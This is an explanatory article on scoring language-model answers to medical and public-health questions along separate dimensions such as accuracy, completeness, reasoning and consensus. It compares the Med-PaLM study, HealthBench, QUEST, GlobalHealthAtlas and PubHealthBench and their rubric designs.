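# Scoring medical and public-health answers from language models on separate dimensions: accuracy, reasoning, completeness and agreement with consensus

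## Why one correctness score is not enough for health answers

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting it a piece at a time. People now ask them health questions, such as what a drug does, whether a symptom is serious, or who should have a vaccine. Before relying on the answers, people need to know how good they are. The usual way to find out is to give the model a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and report a score, often a single number giving the share of questions the model got right.

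Multiple-choice questions make it easy to compute a single correctness score. MedQA, probably the best-known medical set, imitates the US Medical Licensing Examination and has 1,273 questions in its test portion. A typical question describes a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure, lists his three drugs, reports a heart murmur and asks which of several causes is most likely. The model picks a letter and a program checks it against the answer key, so no person has to read the answers.

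Outside exams, people rarely list possible answers for the model to choose from. They type "Is blood in phlegm serious?" and get back a paragraph or a page. Evaluators can't check this against a correct letter, so they need a standard and a grader. The standard may be a reference answer, which the evaluators treat as correct, or a rubric, which is a set of written rules for turning an answer into a score. Some rubrics consist of criteria, which are single yes-or-no requirements such as "states the maximum daily dose". Others ask for a scale rating, which is one number for the whole answer. The grader may be a doctor, a lay reader or an LLM judge, which is a second language model instructed to grade the first model's answers.

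*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) gave models exam questions without the options and used Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge to decide whether each free-text answer matched the official one. A single verdict of right or wrong works well enough for a diagnosis or the name of a drug, but a page of advice can be right in one respect and wrong in another. The alternative is to score several qualities of the same answer separately. These qualities are called dimensions (some papers say "axes"): whether the statements are true, whether anything important is missing, whether the reasoning holds, and whether the advice agrees with current expert opinion.

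What counts as a good answer also depends on whom the question is about. The answer to a clinical question depends on one patient's age, history and drugs, while a public-health question is about a population, such as how to prevent a disease, contain an outbreak, or protect a town from a chemical hazard. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) presents a public-health benchmark built at the UK Health Security Agency, with 8,090 multiple-choice questions on 687 government guidance documents. The right answer is whatever UK guidance currently recommends. Agencies revise their guidance regularly, and other countries and institutions issue different advice, so a model can give an answer that is out of date or correct only elsewhere. The team dropped questions whose source documents contained withdrawn guidance, and automated the question-writing partly so that they could keep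 updating the benchmark. The two kinds of question overlap (some of the 687 documents address clinicians), but a grader of public-health answers always needs to know the date and the jurisdiction as well as the medicine.

### The Med-PaLM study

The case for separate dimensions rests largely on one Google study, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), which appeared as a preprint in December 2022 and in *Nature* the following July. The study used PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, a version with extra training in following instructions. Flan-PaLM answered 67.6% of the MedQA questions correctly, compared with the previous record of 50.3% and the usual pass mark for people of about 60%. To get this score, the team had the model write out eleven chains of thought (step-by-step reasoning) for each question and took the majority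 answer.

They also had clinicians rate free-text answers to 140 randomly chosen consumer questions: 100 from HealthSearchQA, their own collection of common web searches; 20 from a set that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine; and 20 about medicines. One panel of clinicians wrote answers to all 140. A different panel, nine clinicians from the US, the UK and India, then rated those answers and the models' answers without knowing which was which. Each answer had only one rater.

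The preprint *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) lists the twelve questions in its rubric, which the team developed through interviews and focus groups with clinicians. One question was whether the answer agreed with the scientific consensus, opposed it, or addressed a topic with no clear consensus. Two covered how severe and how likely harm would be if someone acted on the answer. Six covered reading comprehension, recall of facts and reasoning. For each of these abilities, raters judged separately whether the answer showed evidence of the ability and whether it showed evidence of its failure, because a long answer can contain both. The remaining three covered content that should not be there, missing content, and information that would be wrong for a particular group of patients. Five people in India without medical training separately rated how helpful the answers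 were and whether they addressed the question. Later schemes divide answers differently (GlobalHealthAtlas has six dimensions, and HealthBench uses criteria that physicians write for each question), but they share much of this rubric's vocabulary.

Clinicians judged only 61.9% of answers from Flan-PaLM, the record-holding model, to be in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by other clinicians. They thought nearly half of the model's answers omitted something important and 29.7% could lead to harm.

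The 67.6% exam score and the 61.9% rate of agreement with consensus come from different questions, so the difference between them does not measure the gap between exams and reality. The two figures are also close and could be read as consistent, since the model missed about a third of exam questions and departed from consensus about a third of the time. The exam score does not show how the model's answers failed, in particular how often they left things out.

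The team then tried to repair the answers. Clinicians wrote good replies to a sample of consumer questions, and 65 of these examples went into a light form of further training. It left Flan-PaLM's own parameters alone and adjusted only a short string of numbers placed in front of every prompt. The resulting model was Med-PaLM, and the same raters' questions gave these results:

| Share of answers that, in the raters' judgement, | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
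|---|---|---|---|
| agreed with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| omitted important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| contained incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| contained information wrong for some patient group | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| were helpful (lay raters) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Med-PaLM had caught up with the clinicians on consensus and harm, and its omissions had fallen by two thirds. But nearly one in five of its answers included something that should have been left out, compared with about one in seventy for the clinicians, and the extra training had not lowered this rate.

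Merging the rows would have hidden this. Averaged over the two content rows, the share of answers free of each fault rises from about 68% for Flan-PaLM to 83% for Med-PaLM. All of that gain comes from fewer omissions, but the average makes it look like a large and general improvement. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to put the model in front of patients, because a follow-up question or a standard notice can make up for a missing warning but does nothing about a false statement that the reader has no reason to doubt.

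The rise from 16.1% to 18.7% is weak evidence on its own, because it amounts to three or four answers out of 140. The preprint gives overlapping margins of about three points on each figure, and these look more like standard errors; an ordinary 95% margin would be nearer six points. Other results from the same rubric point the other way. According to the preprint, signs of incorrect recall fell from 23.1% to 16.9% of answers, and signs of incorrect reasoning fell from 14.3% to 10.1%. The study therefore doesn't establish that the training made the model less accurate, but it does establish that a very large gain in completeness came without a comparable gain in correctness, which is enough to support scoring the two separately.

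Some of the remaining errors were serious. The raters also judged whether each fault had little or great clinical significance. In the preprint's figures, the share of answers with omissions of great significance fell from 19.6% to 6.4% after the training, while the share with incorrect content of great significance was 8.3% before the training and 10.7% after it. The raters found no incorrect content of great significance in the clinicians' answers.

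In the table, 92.6% of answers agree with consensus, yet 18.7% contain bad content. Raters probably judge agreement with consensus for the answer as a whole, and an answer whose main advice is sound can still include a wrong sentence. Separate scores only help if each measures one thing, and the content question, "Does the answer contain any content it shouldn't?", arguably measures two, because it covers padding as well as falsehood.

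Singhal and colleagues suggest that the scores moved in opposite directions because the training examples taught Med-PaLM to write more detailed answers, which leave out less but have more room for error. In one of their examples, a clinician answered a question about how to stop diarrhoea by saying that most cases clear up untreated, recommending fluids and light meals, and warning against one drug if the cause is an infection. The rater considered this incomplete. Med-PaLM's longer reply included advice to see a doctor if the diarrhoea was severe or lasted more than a few days.

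The explanation is plausible, but the team offered it as a possibility and didn't test it, for instance by comparing long and short answers from the same model. Length also can't fully explain the results. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the successor model Med-PaLM 2, gives median lengths for answers to the same 140 questions: 337.5 characters for physicians, 565.5 for Med-PaLM and 794 for Med-PaLM 2. The physicians wrote the shortest answers, and in the original study the clinicians' answers had both the fewest omissions and the fewest errors. Someone who knows which facts matter can be both brief and complete. The trade-off seems to arise mainly when a writer or model makes up for not knowing what matters by saying more.

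Its successor, Med-PaLM 2, showed a similar pattern at a higher level, scoring 86.5% on MedQA. Physicians compared its answers to 1,066 consumer questions with physicians' answers on nine dimensions, and preferred the model's on eight. They judged that the physician's answer omitted more information in 64.0% of pairs and the model's in 6.3%. The exception was again unwanted content, with more inaccurate or irrelevant material in the model's answer in 26.6% of pairs, more in the physician's in 14.1%, and ties in the rest. A single overall preference would very likely have favored the model and hidden its worse result on unwanted content.

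The original study has weaknesses as a measurement. Only one person rated each answer, so nobody can tell how much of any figure reflects the answers and how much reflects the raters. The harm scale came from hospital incident reporting, and the team warn against assuming that it is valid for written advice. They call the rubric a pilot and say that its dimensions are subjective and not exhaustive. These are reasons to distrust small differences between its numbers, but the fall in omissions from 47.6% to 15.3% is large.

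In a side experiment, the team applied the same kind of training to Flan-PaLM using exam questions, and the resulting model scored 67.2% on MedQA, almost the same as before. This model was trained separately from Med-PaLM, so the comparison with Med-PaLM's free-text answers is only indirect. Still, a reader who saw only the two exam scores would have had no reason to suspect that this kind of training could change a model's answers to patients so much.

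### Where exam scores stand in 2026

Since then, top scores on the exam have come close to the maximum. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 28 model configurations on all 1,273 MedQA questions in October 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol got 1,233 right (96.86%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash got 1,232 (96.78%). Their 95% confidence intervals, each about two percentage points wide, overlap almost entirely. Eleven of the fifteen configurations that generate text in the ordinary way scored above 94%.

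Nananukul and Kejriwal also found that the top scores were close together in a different set of models. Their two best models tied at 94.7% on MedQA, above the 87% they list for human experts, and the top four had overlapping intervals on all four medical benchmarks. On 47% of the questions across those benchmarks, all twelve main models were correct, and on another 3.5% all were wrong, so about half the questions don't help rank these models.

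*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) describes a fully worn-out benchmark as one where evaluation noise hides every meaningful difference between models. MedQA is close to that point for the top models. It still separates weaker ones. The smaller models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test scored from 67.5% to 94.0%, so the score can still help a hospital choose a model to run on its own computers. Other exams also leave more room for improvement. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, the best model scored 83.8%, compared with 90% for human experts.

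A harder exam would restore some separation between the leading models. Fresh questions would address the concern that models may have seen MedQA's public questions in training, though Freyer and colleagues didn't measure the extent of this. Neither change would test the kind of answers that patients read. Freyer and colleagues point out that a model given four options only has to choose among possibilities somebody has already identified, and that accuracy drops when researchers remove the options. The questions are also written as if the information given were enough to settle the matter, which may not be true with a real patient. And because the model only picks a letter, the exam can't show whether it would leave out a warning or add a false sentence in a written answer.

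## Choosing the dimensions and the form of the rubric

Before grading written answers, the evaluator has to decide which dimensions to score and what kind of rubric to use for each. There is no standard list of dimensions. The published schemes overlap considerably, but the same words mean different things in different schemes, and each scheme omits something that is considered essential in another.

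### Four schemes compared

Two well-known scoring schemes are part of benchmarks. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, some with laypeople and some with professionals, and scores the model's next reply on five dimensions. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how HealthBench works, though it was written by a company testing its own product. *From Knowledge to Inference* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlobalHealthAtlas, a set of 280,210 public-health questions with six dimensions for grading the answers.

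The other two come from reviews of earlier evaluations. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies in which people graded the output of language models. They sorted the qualities graded into 17 dimensions under five headings, whose initials spell the framework's name, QUEST. Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, classified published evaluations under seven dimensions. Their 2024 preprint, *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, covers 519 studies and defines each dimension with an example.

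The table groups the dimensions by what they are about. A dash means that the scheme has no score for that quality.

| Quality | GlobalHealthAtlas | HealthBench | QUEST | Bedi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements are true | accuracy | accuracy | accuracy; fabrication, falsification or plagiarism | accuracy |
| Statements have a real source | – | – | part of fabrication | factuality |
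| Nothing needed is missing | completeness | completeness | comprehensiveness | comprehensiveness |
| Reasoning holds | reasoning | – | reasoning | – |
| Advice matches current expert opinion | consensus alignment | part of accuracy | agreement; currency | – |
| Answer fits the person and the request | – | context awareness; instruction following | understanding; relevance; usefulness | – |
| Language suits the reader | terminology norms | communication quality | clarity; empathy | – |
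| Answer explains why | insightfulness | – | – | – |
| Answer does no harm | low levels of three scales | penalty points | harm | – |
| Answer treats groups fairly | – | – | bias | fairness, bias and toxicity |
| Confidence matches the evidence | – | part of accuracy | self-awareness | calibration and uncertainty |
| Answers stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded | – | – | consistency | robustness |
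| Users trust and like it | – | – | trust; satisfaction | – |
| Model is fast and cheap enough | – | – | – | deployment considerations |

Some of these dimensions can't go into a rubric for a single answer. To measure robustness, an evaluator has to ask the same question several times with typos or synonyms and compare the replies. Cost and speed are properties of the model, and a grader can't judge them by reading an answer.

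### The same word with different meanings

All four schemes have a dimension called accuracy, but they define it differently. In GlobalHealthAtlas it means that facts, numbers and names match a reference answer. HealthBench also counts whether the answer signals uncertainty when the evidence is unclear, so a confident statement about an open question can lose accuracy points. In QUEST, Tam and colleagues list omission as a concept related to accuracy, although the scheme has a separate dimension for comprehensiveness. *Bridging the gap*, which offers hospitals a five-part checklist called ACUTE, makes completeness part of accuracy.

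A HealthBench accuracy criterion can require an answer to state a particular true fact, so an answer that never mentions the subject fails it. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and graded the AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of the search results (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). The overviews earned 54.2% of the available accuracy points, but 89% of the lost points came from missing content and only 11% from errors. A reader who takes the score to mean that nearly half of what the overviews said was wrong would be badly misled. Evaluators who want to score truth and completeness separately, as the Med-PaLM results suggest they should, can't rely on the accuracy tag alone.

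The meaning of "factuality" has changed even within one framework. For Bedi and colleagues, it means that the answer comes from a source that a reader can find and check, so an accurate answer can be "factually incorrect" if the model invented its citation. Their example of a factual answer, about the symptoms of type 2 diabetes, links to a page on type 1 diabetes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, adopted Bedi's seven dimensions for a review of 187 studies but redefined factuality as alignment with perceived consensus, together with correct citations. They also added an eighth dimension, readability and usability, because so many eye-care studies measured it.

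"Consensus" also means different things in different rubrics. GlobalHealthAtlas uses it for agreement with established science and with bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO). In HealthBench, "consensus criteria" refers to agreement among physicians about what a good answer should do. Google's overviews earned 84.2% on those criteria, but this score doesn't measure how often they followed official guidance. QUEST's nearest equivalent, "agreement", covers both consistency with established facts and whether the answer contradicts itself. Conflicting with the facts and self-contradiction are different faults, because an answer can be internally consistent and still follow a withdrawn guideline.

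### What the schemes leave out

Only QUEST has a dimension for harm. GlobalHealthAtlas includes danger in its descriptions of low scores for accuracy, reasoning and consensus alignment. An accuracy score of 2, for example, means either a dangerous public-health error or a severe factual contradiction, so someone who has only the scores can't count the dangerous answers. HealthBench subtracts points for harmful content but combines the penalties with everything else scored in the same dimension. Bedi and colleagues cover toxicity, defined as stereotypes and prejudice, but have no dimension for advice that could injure a patient.

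Neither benchmark scores fairness, and GlobalHealthAtlas has no score for uncertainty. It may even discourage models from expressing honest doubt, because its consensus scale gives 4 out of 10 to an answer that sounds like an opinion rather than a fact. HealthBench has no score for reasoning, which the Med-PaLM raters had judged separately. This is defensible if users see only the final reply, but a health agency that wants to check causal arguments would have to add its own reasoning score.

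Most evaluators use far fewer dimensions than the frameworks offer. Of the 519 studies Bedi and colleagues reviewed, 95.4% assessed accuracy, 15.8% assessed fairness, bias and toxicity, and 1.2% assessed calibration and uncertainty. They blame a lack of agreement about which dimensions suit which task. In ophthalmology, Zhang and colleagues found that 176 of 187 studies assessed accuracy and five assessed calibration, while only 15 covered four or more dimensions. A more recent review, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, found that 93 of 247 studies assessed fairness and inclusiveness, and almost none assessed safety, privacy or security. The reviews evidently classify studies differently, since this one found that only 143 of the 247 assessed accuracy, so the larger share for fairness may not mean that evaluators have started to pay more attention to it.

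### Scale ratings

The simplest rubric rates each dimension on a scale, as GlobalHealthAtlas does. Each of its six scales runs up to 10, with a short description of every level. On completeness, an answer gets 5 if it covers the core concept but lacks important supporting details, 8 if it misses one minor detail, and 10 if it contains everything in the reference answer.

Using the same scales for every question saves a lot of work. Yan and colleagues wrote six scales that they could apply to every question in the set, in any language, as long as it had a reference answer. A hospital with 50 questions and two graders could adopt the scales and start grading the same afternoon.

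But a numeric score doesn't show what was wrong with an answer. Two answers may both get 7 for completeness even though one lacks a secondary detail and the other lacks a warning that the grader thought unimportant. Yan and colleagues have their grader, a language model, write a reason beside each score. This helps someone who reads individual results, but the reasons are lost once the scores are averaged.

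Scales can also mix the dimensions they are supposed to separate. The GlobalHealthAtlas accuracy scale gives 3 to an answer that gets the general topic right but misses all the specific values, which is an omission. It gives 7 or 8 to correct answers with slightly loose or different phrasing, so the difference between those two scores reflects style, not accuracy.

### Criteria with tags

HealthBench instead uses a separate list of criteria for each conversation, written by physicians. Each criterion has a tag for one of the five dimensions and a point value, from +10 for something the answer should contain to −10 for something it should not. For the overviews that Agnoli and colleagues graded, the median list had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid. One of their examples gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another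 subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A program adds up the points for the criteria met, including any negative points, and divides the total by the sum of all the positive points in the rubric. An answer that meets every criterion with positive points and none with negative points scores 1.

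Ravichandran and colleagues give an example in which a clinician asks about a patient with hemophilia, a clotting disorder, whose joint bleed won't stop and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric awards 10 points for saying in the first sentence or two that the clinician should call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids, and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help. The company's assistant recommended fluids but gave no dose and never mentioned calling anyone, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, or −0.12. If the same answer had begun by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have earned 17 out of 25, or 0.68. The rubric counts that one omission twice, as a lost reward and as a penalty. This is severe, but the explicit weights at least let others see and dispute the judgement about severity.

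Evaluators then have to decide how to handle negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each one to zero. Agnoli and colleagues let individual answers score below zero and raise only negative averages to zero, which they describe as HealthBench's own practice. The choice matters for safety because raising every negative score to zero gives a dangerous answer the same score as a useless one.

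To get a score for one dimension, the evaluator keeps only the criteria with that tag and does the same division: points earned on that dimension over positive points available on it. Questions whose rubric has no criterion for the dimension drop out. Agnoli and colleagues obtained these scores for Google's overviews:

| Dimension | Share of available points | Overviews with such a criterion |
|---|---|---|
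| Communication quality | 64.7% | 1,628 |
| Accuracy | 54.2% | 3,016 |
| Instruction following | 32.4% | 477 |
| Context awareness | 32.3% | 2,401 |
| Completeness | 21.6% | 2,922 |

Each row covers a different set of questions. Only about one overview in seven had a criterion for instruction following, and those questions may be unusual in other ways. Comparing two products on the same row is fair if both answered the same questions, but comparing different rows is riskier, because a low score may mean either that the product is weak on that dimension or that the physicians required more on it.

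### What criteria catch and what they miss

The best argument for specific criteria is that they catch errors a general question misses. Some HealthBench rubrics include a general requirement that the answer contain no factually incorrect information, and 93.4% of the overviews graded on it passed. But for 2,065 questions, the physicians had also named particular inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to watch for, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews answering these questions, 22.2% made at least one of those claims. Agnoli and colleagues report such claims in 28% of overviews that had passed the general check. Some of the discrepancy may come from advice that is harmful without being false, and the grader was itself a language model (GPT-4.1). Even so, a grader seems much more likely to find an error when told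 what to look for.

The corresponding weakness is that criteria cover only what their writers thought of. Of the 3,474 overviews in the study, 2,065 had a rubric that named a specific bad claim and 861 had one with the general check. At least 548, nearly one in six, had neither. A false statement in one of those overviews lowered the score only if it replaced a true statement that the rubric required.

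Writing criteria also takes a lot of work. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, or 75,000 in all. Building it took 141 physicians, and a second physician reviewed every case. About 42% of the criteria apply to only one case, so they can't be reused directly for a new question.

*GAPS* (2025), which promotes a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted their criteria without a transparent rationale or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. The objection has some merit, since nobody can derive from first principles that fluids are worth 7 points and a dose 8. But dropping the weights doesn't solve the problem. In ClinConsensus every criterion counts the same, so missing an allergy check would lower the score as much as missing a dietary tip. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge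 that equal weights don't capture how serious each error is.

The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own. When Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to write answers to 285 of the cases, the answers met only 34% of the criteria on average. Physicians in practice are brief, while answers that mention everything score higher on a long list of criteria. Scores also depend on the mix of criteria. Google's overviews met 91% of HealthBench's general consensus criteria for accuracy and completeness, but only 43% of the criteria specific to a question. They scored 76.7% on questions with two or three criteria and 35.7% on questions with eight or more. Agnoli and colleagues suspect that the gap is partly because the short lists contain more of the general criteria.

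Language models can write the criteria more cheaply. *GAPS* generates them from clinical guidelines. *CLR-voyance* (2026) instructs a model to write a rubric for each hospital case, with at least one criterion for every HealthBench dimension. That rule solves the problem of dimensions with no criteria on some questions, but it may produce trivial criteria, since not every question needs a test of instruction following.

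### GlobalHealthAtlas and the case for a public-health test

Yan and colleagues used a language model to write the questions in GlobalHealthAtlas. They started with more than 35,500 documents, mostly from WHO's online repository, and divided the text into passages. The model wrote a question from a passage, then an answer that used only that passage, and then a chain of thought leading to the answer. The questions cover 15 domains, from vaccination to occupational health, and 17 languages. About half are multiple-choice and half ask for a written answer.

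In another automated filtering step, an LLM judge scored each item from 0 to 5 on the quality of the question, the quality of the answer, relevance to the source text and overall consistency. The team combined the four scores using weights that seven senior health experts had chosen by vote, and discarded every item below 4.5. Fourteen experts then scored a 5% sample (14,010 items) by the same rules, and their average was 4.503. Yan and colleagues take this as support for the quality of the data, but every item was supposed to have reached 4.5 already. Unless almost all the experts' scores were exactly 4.5, the experts scored a good share of the sample below that threshold.

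The questions also tend to be undated, because the instructions to the model forbid phrases such as "according to the report" so that each question makes sense alone. One of the published examples, in Spanish, asks for the maximum daily sodium intake that WHO recommends for the general population. The reference answer is 100 millimoles, or 6 grams of salt. WHO's 2012 guideline sets the limit at about 5 grams of salt, which is not among the options, so a model with current knowledge cannot choose a correct answer.

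Yan and colleagues built the dataset because they believe that clinical tests don't show whether a model can handle public health. Their evidence is a model with 8 billion parameters that they tuned on clinical data. It scored 7.18 out of 10 on clinical items and 5.25 on GlobalHealthAtlas. By itself, the drop proves little, because the public-health items may simply be harder or the marking stricter. Their other 8-billion-parameter model, which they tuned on GlobalHealthAtlas, also did better on the clinical items. A comparison of the two models is more informative:

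| Test | Tuned on clinical data | Tuned on GlobalHealthAtlas |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical items, average score | 7.18 | 7.21 |
| Clinical items, multiple-choice | 78.2% | 72.3% |
| GlobalHealthAtlas, average score | 5.25 | 6.53 |
| GlobalHealthAtlas, multiple-choice | 61.1% | 89.0% |
| A separate public-health dataset, average score | 4.70 | 6.10 |

The two models score nearly the same on the clinical average but differ by 1.28 points on GlobalHealthAtlas. A reader who saw only the clinical average would expect them to do equally well on public health.

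It's less clear why they differ. The same team produced the questions, the scales, the public-health model and the language model that graded the answers, so a model trained on the team's material may have learned to write answers that the team's grader scores highly. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice results, which show a large gap and need only an answer key, but those questions come from the same process as the training data. The separate dataset doesn't, though its scores still depend on the team's own scales.

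On a sample of 2,000 GlobalHealthAtlas questions, the base model scored 6.49 before public-health tuning and 6.53 after it. On the full test set the gain was larger, from 5.93 to 6.62. The clinical model scored 5.25, well below all of these figures. The gap may therefore exist because clinical tuning made a model worse at public-health questions, rather than because public-health tuning made one better. In either case, a good clinical score is weak evidence of a good public-health score, and an evaluator who cares about both should test both.

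### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down who will ask the questions, who will read the answers and what they will do next. Bedi's later benchmark MedHELM, which *Large language models in healthcare* lists among recent frameworks, likewise begins with a classification of real medical tasks that clinicians have checked.

2. List the ways in which an answer could fail that reader. For a parent with a feverish child, the worst failure is probably a missing warning sign. For an official planning a vaccination campaign, it may be withdrawn guidance or a false claim about what caused an outbreak. Include harm, uncertainty and fairness in the list even if the scheme that served as a model has no place for them.

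3. Keep a dimension only if a low score on it would change a decision. Graders have limited time, and Tam and colleagues found that studies with lay graders tended to use more people but fewer dimensions. Drop dimensions that suit another product or reader. Context awareness includes asking clarifying questions, which matters more for a chatbot than for a one-off search summary. The GlobalHealthAtlas terminology scale rewards dense professional language, so it would mark down a good answer to the parent.

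4. Define each dimension in a sentence or two, and say where the awkward cases go: a missing fact, outdated advice, an overconfident claim, an invented citation. If a fault will count under two dimensions, decide that on purpose.

5. Choose the form for each dimension separately. Use criteria where an expert can say in advance what the answer must contain or must not say, which is usually possible for completeness and for known dangers. Keep a general check for errors that nobody anticipated. Use a scale for qualities of the whole answer, such as clarity.

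6. Try the rubric on about twenty answers, including some with a planted fault such as a deleted warning or a wrong dose. If the planted fault doesn't lower the intended score, or lowers three others as well, rewrite the definitions before paying anyone to grade the rest.

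## Scoring factual accuracy

An accuracy score should measure whether the statements in an answer are true. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can check which option the model chose. If the model wrote its own answer, a grader can compare the whole text with a reference answer, or split it into individual claims and check each one. The scoring method affects the score a great deal, sometimes more than the choice of model does.

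### Matching a chosen option

Option matching, the method used for MedQA, requires no judgement. On the single-choice questions in GlobalHealthAtlas, Yan and colleagues give an accuracy score of 10 for choosing the right option and 0 for any other response, including choosing two options or none.

PubHealthBench, the set of 8,090 questions on UK government guidance, gives each question one correct option and six wrong ones, so guessing would score about 14%. In 2025 Harris and colleagues tested 24 models on it without letting them search the web. GPT-4.5 got 92.5% right. GPT-4.1 and o1, which the team ran on a sample of 760 questions to save money, got 92.2% and 91.8%.

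For comparison, five staff members who were not public-health specialists answered 600 of the questions with a search engine but no AI tools, and scored 88%. The team advised them to spend no more than about two minutes on each question. The score therefore represents a quick search by a member of the public, and a specialist might do much better.

A program that only compares answer letters can't distinguish a wrong answer from a missing one. Harris and colleagues counted refusals as errors, which gave GPT-4o a score of 80.7% on the sample. Excluding refusals raised the score to 91.8%. Someone who saw only the lower figure would probably underestimate the model's knowledge.

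The answer key can also be flawed. Experts reviewed 800 of the questions and marked about 5.5% as invalid or ambiguous, usually because one of the supposedly wrong options was as good as the official answer. The 24 models still averaged about 60% on the invalid questions, which is close to the roughly 50% expected from a model that knows the guidance but has to guess between two good options.

On a question like that, a match or mismatch doesn't show whether the model was right, but it still counts towards the model's accuracy. The effect on the total is small. If 94.5% of the questions are sound and a perfect model gets half of the rest, it scores about 97%, the ceiling the team estimates. Leaving out the invalid questions raises GPT-4.5's score on the sample only from 92.9% to 94.2%. An effect of this size hardly matters when comparing scores of 92% and 75%, but it is larger than the gaps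 between the three leading models.

Finding the invalid questions isn't easy either. Two experts who labelled 150 questions from an early version agreed on 81% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.39. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree.)

The options in a multiple-choice question can give away the answer. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which models scored 6.7 percentage points above chance with the question hidden. In the same work, removing the options lowered accuracy by 39.4% on average for models and 22.3% for people.

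### Comparing free text with a reference answer

Harris and colleagues asked the models the 760 sampled questions again without the answer options. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, then compared each reply with the official answer, the guidance passage the question was based on and five related passages, and marked the reply correct or incorrect.

Every model scored lower on the free-text version than on multiple choice. o1 did best with 74%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 71%. GPT-4.5 had scored slightly higher than both on multiple choice but got only 59% on free text, so option matching had hidden a large difference between the models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that an agency could run on its own computers, dropped from 81% to 19%. Nobody tested people on the free-text version, so their 88% on multiple choice is not a baseline for it.

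The judge's instructions require an answer to include every key detail and to add nothing that the supplied passages don't contain. A true answer can therefore fail for saying too much or for leaving something out, which is a fault that belongs under completeness, so the drop doesn't mean that a quarter of o1's answers were false. When the team had another model sort the failures, the main problems were omissions and contradictions, and extra recommendations were a smaller one.

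Some of the contradictions were real errors about timing and treatment, each involving a single number or instruction in an answer that reads well. o1 answered that a care home should keep up heightened surveillance after a scabies outbreak for four weeks from the end of treatment, but the guidance sets 12 weeks from the date when the last known case developed symptoms. The model also advised waiting at least 12 months between two meningitis vaccines that UK clinicians can give at any interval. It advised stopping an influenza drug that clinicians should continue while they test for resistance.

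A scale rating can record more than a yes or no. The GlobalHealthAtlas accuracy scale, which also penalises omissions and loose wording, has these levels for free-text answers:

| Score | The answer | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | has nothing to do with the question | invented or irrelevant content |
| 1 | reaches wrong conclusions or names the wrong things | falsehood |
| 2 | contains a dangerous error or severe contradiction | falsehood |
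| 3 | "misses all specific values/data" | missing detail |
| 4 | lacks the most critical figure | missing detail |
| 5 | is correct "but phrased ambiguously" | wording |
| 6 | is correct but not precise enough | missing detail |
| 7–9 | is correct, with looser wording or a different style | wording |
| 10 | matches every number, name and conclusion | – |

Only the three lowest scores cover false statements, and there is no obvious score for an answer with five correct figures and one wrong but harmless one. The error is too mild for a 2, but scores of 5 and above are for answers with no factual errors, so graders have to improvise.

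The bottom of the scale is also oddly ordered, because a dangerous error scores higher than a wrong conclusion. A 10 means only that the answer matches the reference, which may conflict with current guidance.

Yan and colleagues report averages that combine single-choice and free-text questions. The right letter always gets 10 for accuracy, while a correct free-text answer in slightly different words may get 8. A model's average accuracy therefore depends partly on the mix of question types, and a difference between its scores on the two types is weak evidence of which type is harder for it.

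### Truth and faithfulness to the supplied guidance

Feldman and colleagues, several of whom had worked on PubHealthBench, replaced its single free-text verdict with four separate criteria. They also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds the passages of guidance most relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt. With these passages, ten of the eleven models scored between 95.6% and 99.5% on multiple choice. The smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, scored 66.4%.

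For the free-text test, the models received up to 15 passages per question. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked each answer pass or fail on each criterion, using a reference answer and the one passage the question was based on. Two human experts independently marked 100 of the answers to check the judge's marks.

| Criterion | What an answer must do to pass | Pass rate, medium and large models | Kappa, judge with each expert | Kappa, expert with expert |
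|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | add no claim or advice that is absent from the passage | about half to two thirds; best 64% | 0.64, 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Completeness | include all key points needed to answer | typically 88–97% | 0.59, 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Factual consistency | be accurate wherever it draws on the passage | indicative only | 0.06, 0.17 | 0.46 |
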